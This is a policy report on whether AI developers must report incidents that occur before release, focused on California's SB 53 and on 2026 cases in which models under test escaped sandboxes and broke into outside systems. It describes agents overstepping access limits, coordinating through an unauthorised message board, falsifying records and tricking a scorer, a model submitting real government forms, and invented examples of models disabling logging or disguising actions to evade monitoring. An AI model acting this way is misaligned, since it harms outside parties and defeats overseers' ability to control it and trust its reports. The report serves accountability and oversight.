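# Reporting duties for AI incidents during internal use and pre-deployment testing

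## What happens to a frontier model before release, and what can go wrong?

A duty to report pre-release AI incidents legally requires an AI developer to tell a public authority if, before a model is released to the public, the model behaves dangerously or someone breaches its security. For weeks or months before release, the developer tests the model, uses it for its own software and research, and sometimes gives selected partners access. In the summer of 2026, models being tested broke into the systems of real companies, and it was unclear which of these incidents, if any, a developer had to report.

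The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, so a company can meet this definition while its model is still in training.

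### From training to release

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, a program uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, until the model predicts that text well. Post-training turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. Much of post-training works by trial and error, with the model attempting tasks and the program rewarding success. The model therefore takes actions, in a confined setting, before its training is over.

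The best-documented case of the later stages is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results, reports that the company saved snapshots (copies of the model at successive points) during training and also kept a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Early signs of strong abilities worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening an early version to wide internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its infrastructure. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24.

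Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model for its skill in cyberattacks, its usefulness to someone building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, its capacity for manipulation, and the risk that people would lose control of it. On April 7 Anthropic announced the model and offered it to some organisations that maintain important software, only for cybersecurity work. The company decided against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

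These stages overlap. Anthropic's staff were already using the model during pre-deployment testing, which is the evaluation of a model's abilities and behaviour before the developer offers it to outsiders. Most of the results in the system card come from the final snapshot, but some of the troubling actions it describes came from earlier versions inside the company, so an incident before release may involve a version that nobody outside will ever see. Anthropic also found some of the problems in its own safety processes only after internal use had started.

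Researchers define internal use, or internal deployment, in different ways. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Stix and colleagues on governing internal deployment, limits the term to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, instead counts any model the developer uses for AI research, engineering, training data, evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can buy the same model. This broader definition covers a real risk, because a public model with wide permissions inside the company can do things there that it cannot do for a customer, but the narrower definition is the relevant one for incidents before release.

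*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that an internal model often has access to training systems, security controls and the company's code. A mistake there can have much wider effects than a bad answer in a chat window. A model that helps write training code or generate training data could also pass a fault on to its successor.

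Outsiders may get access to a model to evaluate it, as testers do, or to use it, as partners do, and the law may treat the two differently. Under California's law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. By that definition, the testers of Mythos Preview probably did not receive a deployed model, but the cybersecurity partners probably did, even though the general public had no access.

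### Why safeguards come off during tests

Developers normally add safeguards to a public model. Post-training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. Testers often remove some or all of these safeguards. A model's refusal to write an attack program is weak evidence that it can't write one, and that ability matters if someone later steals the weights or gets the model to stop refusing. OpenAI (2026) explained in an August 2026 statement on cyber tests by outside partners that some evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards "to measure underlying capability". Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols.

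The practice is sound, but it carries a risk. The least restrained version of a model exists mainly inside the company or on a tester's machines, where safety depends on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing without its production classifiers had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

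### The gap between internal and public models

Since testing takes time, a developer's newest model is nearly always ahead of the one it sells. How far ahead, and for how long, is harder to establish. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. One outside evaluator had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in 2025, but OpenAI's staff may well have had it for longer. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. These figures don't establish a trend, because they include only what the companies chose to publish, and for many models nobody outside the company knows the figure.

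Companies may hold a model back for competitive advantage as well as for testing, because a model that speeds up research is worth most to a company whose rivals lack it. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, reproduces a September 2026 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux called the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before general availability, and wrote that his team had moved some plans forward by six months because of it. As a product lead, he has reason to praise the model, but the changed schedule is a fairly concrete claim. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average. Delaney and colleagues expect such gains to make companies slower to release their best research models, which would widen the gap.

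The most recent account suggests a wide gap between unreleased and released models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, none of whom quantified the gap. Some of the evidence is public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

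Outsiders have examined companies' internal models fairly closely once, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have dropped out without the public learning of it.

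The gap has also prompted proposals for legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have the model for at least 90 days before any such use. Amodei's rule would temporarily bar the most consequential kind of internal use. With Patel's amendment, that use would begin only after release, so incidents during it would no longer be pre-release incidents.

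### Four events that are easy to confuse

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. A pre-release incident is any dangerous model behaviour or security event that arises in training, testing or internal use before public release. News coverage tends to group several different things under such a label. The examples that follow are invented.

A *bad test result* is a finding about what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a model without safeguards might outscore trained virologists on questions about growing dangerous viruses. That result is alarming, and it may determine whether the company releases the model. But it is at most a borderline case of an incident, because the test worked as intended and nothing left the laboratory.

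An *incident during a test* is an event that the test was not supposed to allow. For example, a company might ask its model to repair a mock payroll system in a sandbox where a technician has mistakenly left a network connection open. If the model finds the connection, reaches a real payroll firm and alters the records of real employees, the firm is harmed even though the model was only being tested.

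The payroll and virus cases differ in whether the model crossed a boundary that the testers had set. Testers do not always set such boundaries clearly. In a July 2026 cyber test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models internet access but did not tell them how they could use it. According to OpenAI, the institute had to decide afterwards which of their actions to count as out of bounds.

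An *incident during ordinary internal use* happens while employees are using a model for work rather than testing it. For example, an engineer asks the company's newest model to speed up a slow overnight job. The model finds that the system that logs its actions takes up much of the running time, so it switches the logging off and doesn't mention this in its summary of the work. Nobody is hurt and no outside system is affected, but the company no longer has a full record of what its most capable model did that night. Such incidents may also be the hardest to notice, because nobody is watching for them the way testers would.

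A *security event* is a breach of the protections around the model, whether or not the model itself does anything. For example, a contractor might copy the weights to a private drive and sell them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and train away its refusals, and the developer can't stop them. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes unreleased models as a prime target for theft and sabotage, by states among others. Delaney and colleagues add that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, but the thief gets a better model, and perhaps a copy that never had safeguards. Security events can also overlap with the other categories, since a model might copy out its own weights during a test.

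### Three ways a government can find out

An *event report* is due after something has happened. California requires frontier developers to send one to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", the statutory term for a short list of events. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

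Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send Cal OES a *periodic risk summary* every three months or on another reasonable schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

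*Notice before release* depends on the developer's decision to release the model. In California, the developer must publish a transparency report before or at the moment of deployment, so officials read it at the same time as the public. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. This approach resembles ordinary product safety, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that the analogy is flawed. Cars are crash-tested and toys are tested for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the buyer, whereas a frontier model can do damage while only its developer has access to it.

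The three differ most in timing. Suppose staff discover on March 3 that the model has switched off its logs, and its public release is planned for June. Under an event-report rule like California's, the company must tell the authority by March 18, but only if the episode meets the legal definition. A quarterly summary might arrive in April, but it summarises risk assessments and might give the episode one sentence or none. Notice before release would come in June, by which time the company may have retrained the model and have a different version to describe. If the company shelves the model, there will be no notice. OpenAI described the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, so a notice tied to release would not have covered it.

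## Which pre-release incidents are known, and how did they become public?

The public first learned of the Hugging Face break-in on July 16, 2026, when the company announced that an autonomous AI agent (a model that carries out a task by taking many actions on a computer) had broken into part of its live systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, as Axios noted in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability. Most of the other incidents on record for 2026 became public after that, some because OpenAI's announcement led another developer to search its own logs.

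### What OpenAI had seen before the break-in

OpenAI published a chronology in August that starts two months before the attack. On May 8, during training, an agent tried to bypass its network restrictions because it could not finish its task without internet access. By May 26, other agents had reached the internet without permission and were leaving one another messages through a shared internal service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team observed both kinds of behaviour.

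Another warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the service that the agents were misusing had crashed, investigators found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, applied fixes and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The next day agents reached the internet again, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

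On July 6, before the break-in, OpenAI told one outside company, JFrog, about the flaw that the agents had exploited. JFrog makes the software behind the misused service, and software makers routinely receive such vulnerability disclosures so that they can repair their products. OpenAI's account of those weeks includes no notice to a government.

OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. But one team had seen forbidden internet access in May, about eight weeks before OpenAI connected its models with the attack. A reporting duty that starts at discovery would therefore have to specify whose discovery counts. *Incident 1604*, the entry on the case in the public AI Incident Database, also lists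 a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier and that the executives ignored them.

### From breach to attribution

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. On July 17, the day after the public announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside their own network, but they had no reason yet to link it to Hugging Face.

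On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. These findings linked the agents to the attack, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

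Attribution took ten days from the start of the main intrusion on July 11. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came after eight days, and the announcement followed two days later.

It is harder to establish what governments knew. Combs reported on July 23, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI would not say whether OpenAI had told it, and that neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had replied. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. This does not establish which authorities it contacted or when. California officials later said the case did not meet the threshold for a report under state law.

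### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI called its first statement preliminary at the time, and several parts needed correcting. On July 21, it attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and to "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the unnamed model was the research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services and had got into a few more accounts during other tests.

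The first statement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the statement did not mention that staff had seen related behaviour in May, June and early July. OpenAI disclosed these earlier observations in stages, first in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and then in its full technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the 37-page report to August 26.

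The August report also revealed that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access inside OpenAI's systems, using material left over from the earlier activity. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, although OpenAI stresses that it had different post-training. In July the company had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with that statement, but it shows that the problem was not limited to one unusual prototype.

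Outsiders also changed the account. OpenAI had said in July that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. On September 25, researchers at a start-up called Parse published their own reconstruction of the agents' actions. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI responded that the findings matched activity it was already investigating.

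None of this proves bad faith. OpenAI published within two days of the alert, and a company that publishes so early will get things wrong. But the last correction, about the company's earlier warnings, was the most important one for outsiders.

### The METR and Redwood Research review

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

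OpenAI set the review period as the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The period left out the events in training that began in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure. By agreement, the reviewers did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how well the company investigated and repaired it. They also did not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents.

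Within those limits, the reviewers eventually had good access. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and reasoned during a run) by searching for signs of intrusion. A review that ended after two days would have relied on this narrow sample, chosen by the company under review. The reviewers returned twice, for six days in total, and on the last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

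The review also had limits unrelated to the agreement. The three reviewers could not read so much material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. Governments and anyone else who receives an incident report about a capable model will have to consider that the model may have tampered with the evidence.

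OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One of the removals they note concerned how the main model was trained and used.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said there was "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI answered part of that question in its report, but this is the company's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication or check its claims. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist the company's lawyers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which may reveal more.

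### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic found its first cases by reviewing its test runs after OpenAI's announcement. On July 23 it stopped all its cyber tests and began to review 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access.

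Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the environment, on July 27. It publicly disclosed the cases on July 30, six days after finding them. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In one case, a public software registry had automatically removed a harmful package that the model had uploaded, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search.

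The three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. It is unclear whether Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 before releasing them, so those two incidents may not strictly be pre-release. They still belong in the record because the models ran without their public safeguards in the same sort of test.

The July search missed a case because the AI agent used to go through the records overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for an outside review that METR was preparing. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made it public on September 9, almost eight months after the event. By then the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing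 and training and had found no other case as severe as the four.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case on August 4, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own cyber tests. Because the institute was running the test, it did not depend on the developer to tell it about the incident.

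### Visa applications and a false police tip

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a set of milder events. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It named none of the organisations and gave less detail than usual, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

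In the best-known of these cases, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department visa form, but when the copy failed to load, it submitted the real form on the department's live website (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. It is unclear when Anthropic noticed the applications, but five months passed between the first one and publication.

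Anthropic had already searched its cyber tests for models that had reached real systems before the 19 August applications, but the visa task was not a cyber test. The wider scan it described in September covered other kinds of testing, though the published result concerned only events at least as severe as the break-ins. A developer can therefore truthfully report finding nothing else that severe even if a model in another test has filed forms with a government.

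In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic detected the incident. The White House responded to the October disclosures by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, which a company can't do until it has detected them.

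### Meta, Google and a German website

In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a containment failure, and warned that others might have had failures they had not disclosed. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) later reported cases that Meta and Google, respectively, confirmed. In both cases, a model under test entered real companies' systems. It is unclear how long either developer had known.

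Two further cases involve OpenAI. On July 20, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different pre-release model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub. Reuters reported the other case in September, linking OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local describes the incident as previously undisclosed.

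By then, OpenAI had published a statement with two sets of updates, a conference talk and a long technical report that covers events in May. The technical report was about Hugging Face, so its omission of the German case does not show that the company hid it. Still, a reader who had followed every official document on the Hugging Face incident, the best-documented of the year, would not have learned about the German case.

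### The cases and how they came out

| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Told before publication | Who made it public, and how long after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13, after related activity from May | Alert on July 19, link on July 20 | Law enforcement, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 16 (5 days); OpenAI as the source, July 21 (10 days) |
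| OpenAI: sandbox escape and GitHub post | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI, July 20 |
| OpenAI: German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | Reuters, September (about 4 months) |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | Irregular and the three organisations, though one could not be reached | Anthropic, July 30 (over 3 months for the earliest) |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | All affected parties | Anthropic, September 9 (almost 8 months) |
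| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a UK government test | July | Unclear | The institute ran the test | UK AI Security Institute, August 4 (weeks) |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Unclear | State Department and White House | Anthropic, October 9 (5 months for the first) |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Late September | Philadelphia police | Anthropic, October 9 (over 2 months) |
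| Meta: entry to another company's systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Public by August |
| Google: entry to three companies' systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Public by September |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay in disclosure usually came before the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic took up to three months to find its first three break-ins and then six days to publish them. A legal deadline that starts at discovery, like California's 15 days, would have covered only those six days. OpenAI's early warnings are the main exception, because some of its staff had noticed the behaviour long before anyone outside heard of it.

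### What the record can show about frequency

Known incidents show that at least four developers have had models enter outside systems without permission during tests, starting no later than January 2026. The number of incidents depends on how they are counted. Anthropic treats four test runs that hit the same organisation as one incident. In the table, the 20 visa applications take up one row, as does an attack by 700 agents.

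An incident rate also depends heavily on the denominator, as Anthropic's figures show. Its first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in the July review, or about one run in 23,500. After the wider search, it had four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts came from work with less opportunity for a break-in, so the lower rate does not mean that the models were safer. Neither rate can be applied to other developers, whose models, tests and safeguards differ.

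Many of the events announced between July and October were months old and surfaced together because companies had started to look for them, so the cluster of announcements does not show that incidents were becoming more common. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found, including events with little effect on anyone, so its long list is poor evidence that its models misbehave more than its rivals' models do.

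Incidents confined to a developer's own network are probably missing from the public record more often than those that harm outsiders, because nobody outside the company is in a position to notice them. An outsider who is harmed may notice and speak up, as Hugging Face did. The public knows about the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service in late June only because the Hugging Face attack followed and OpenAI had to explain how that attack came about.

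*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, proposes that Congress ask every frontier developer how often in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company disclosed to a government, an affected party or the public. Developers could count only the events they had detected, but even that count would be new information.

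## Does California's law require incidents in testing and internal use to be reported?

SB 53 applies to models that a developer has never released, so an incident in testing or internal use can be reportable. Few will be, because the law requires reports for only four kinds of event, three of which involve deaths, injuries or enormous damage. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only under the fourth, which concerns models that deceive their developers. Whether it does qualify is a closer question than California officials have suggested.

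### Unreleased models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more ...", and does not limit this duty to models on sale. The bill defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, not by who has access to it. The word "deploying" appears in the duty to publish a transparency report but not in the duty to report incidents.

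The required contents of the report also suggest that the law covers internal incidents. A developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The last item would make little sense if internal incidents were exempt. One of the act's opening findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor effects after deployment. A developer could cite it for a narrower reading, but a general finding is weak support against a provision that explicitly mentions internal use.

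The law is less clear on whether a partly trained model counts. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the training must already have used that much. But it also refers to a company starting to train a frontier model, which suggests that a model counts from the start of training. This may matter little in practice, because models take actions mostly in post-training, which counts towards the total.

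The duty does not cover smaller models, although the law encourages developers to report incidents involving them. This exclusion may already matter, because Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at Anthropic, told a legislative hearing in August that one of the company's own break-ins involved a model that was not a frontier model. She asked whether the threshold should be lowered.

### Four kinds of incident

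| Kind of incident | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or tampering | Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authority | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
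| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes that the bill's backers had accepted by September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns. One change limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The legislature therefore knew that it was leaving out dangerous events that hurt nobody.

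Reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and only large developers face penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

### The Hugging Face break-in, condition by condition

Within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the case with the legal definition. The break-in had injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so it did not fall under the three categories that depend on harm. The remaining category, deception, applies only if the facts meet all of its conditions.

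The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July the evidence for this was limited. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might qualify, since they had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide their actions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had falsified small parts of their records to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI ran the test, so an agent that fooled the scorer would have misled OpenAI about whether it had really passed. The law does not define "deceptive techniques", and a court might require something closer to human intent, but this condition now looks easier to meet than it did in July.

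The model must also have used the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents defeated a control, because OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. But they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deception, and they falsified records to improve a score. OpenAI could therefore argue that its models deceived it and subverted its controls, but did not use the deception to subvert the controls. The state could answer that a developer monitors its agents through records of what they did, so an agent that falsifies those records subverts monitoring, even if it does so only to improve a score. The state's argument seems better, although it would be stronger if the falsification had been more extensive.

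Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was evaluating its models, but the test was meant to measure how well they could exploit software flaws in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company, let alone designed the test to produce one. They considered the requirement that deception occur outside such an evaluation arguably met.

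The hardest condition to meet is that the model's conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena accept that a model able to carry out cyberattacks on its own can do more damage, but note that most improvements in AI have the same effect. They think a break-in with no injuries and modest losses falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute.

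Some facts support treating the break-in as reportable. Two of the routes to catastrophe listed in the law are a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and the break-in involved both. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that the case was a real-world example of how AI can now carry out an entire attack autonomously. The law also sets no baseline for "increased". The break-in revealed a greater risk than most people in June believed models in testing posed, but it may have added much less to what OpenAI already knew about its models' hacking skills. Even so, the state would have to connect the episode to a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the statute's scale, which would not be easy with the public evidence.

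Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The evidence published since then strengthens the case that deception occurred but adds little to show that the condition on catastrophic risk was met, so their conclusion still seems more likely right than wrong.

They also say the definition is circular. The duty to report depends on whether a model deceived the company and what the episode implies about catastrophic risk, but a company often can't tell until someone has investigated. A report would also have contained little, since OpenAI would not have had to mention the warning signs its staff saw in May and June or explain how it found the breach.

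### Does the law exempt testing?

Some press accounts describe the law's exclusion for evaluations too broadly, suggesting a simpler reason why OpenAI had nothing to report. KQED wrote in July that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local later described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

The exception for evaluations appears only in the deception category. It covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The other three categories have no exception for tests. If a developer lost control of a model during a hacking test and the model disabled a hospital's equipment, killing a patient, the developer would have to report it.

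The exception sensibly spares developers from having to consider whether each bad result in a staged test is an incident under the law. Researchers stage these tests to find out whether a model will deceive or resist the people in charge of it, and a developer may run hundreds of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described one in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer intended for its successor.

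The act's wording does not support KQED's description, which would be right only if "this behavior" meant hacking in general. OpenAI's test did set out to elicit hacking in that broad sense. Under the act, courts must also construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing the authorities promptly of emerging risks, and this favours a narrow exception.

Even read narrowly, the exception could cover a serious event. Suppose a developer tests whether a model will hide its actions from a mock monitoring system, and the model disables the company's real one. The exception might apply because the developer designed the test to elicit deception of its monitoring, but the statute does not make clear whether the exception covers behavior outside the test environment.

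### A theft and a cover-up

Two invented cases show how unevenly the definition works.

In one example, a contractor steals the weights of an unreleased model and sells them abroad. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft is not a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet that definition, so it doesn't require a report even if the developer believes the buyer is planning an attack. If the buyer later uses the model to kill someone, the developer must then report the theft to the state.

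The catastrophic harm category covers only damage that arises from something the model does, such as a cyberattack, and in this case a person copied the weights. A lawyer might still argue that the category applies, because the law counts intangible property and weights that were very expensive to train might be worth more than $1 billion. That argument would be stronger if the model had copied out its own weights, but the state would still have to show that copying a file amounts to losing it.

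The act's whistleblower protections use a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights that results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, since it covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. It does not widen the developer's duty to report, so the developer need not tell the state about a theft that results only in property damage or loss.

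In the other case, an engineer asks an unreleased model to clear old files out of a shared code repository. A monitoring program blocks large deletions, so the model splits the job into hundreds of small ones and labels each as a routine update in the log. The engineer finds out a week later. The false labels are deceptive and defeat the developer's monitoring, and the model used them during ordinary work rather than during a test. That leaves only the condition on catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how some missing files could meet it, so the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident.

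The case for a report would be far stronger if the model had used the same trick to hide that it had copied the passwords to the servers that hold its own weights. A model with those passwords is much closer to evading its developer's control, which the law lists as one way a catastrophe could happen. Whether to report would still be a matter of judgement, initially for the developer. If the developer wrongly decided not to report, it would face no consequence unless the Attorney General found out.

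Some of the real incidents of 2026 are further from meeting the definition. Guru told the hearing that Claude did not escape from a sandbox in Anthropic's first three break-ins, because a misconfigured test had given it internet access. Unless Claude deceived Anthropic, those incidents fall outside the definition. The false homicide tip may have misled the Philadelphia police, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer.

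### The hearing on August 10

The main public evidence of how California applied the law comes from a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on August 10, 2026, recorded in CalMatters' machine-made transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). At the hearing, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said that the summer's incidents had come to light through voluntary disclosure, not a reporting obligation.

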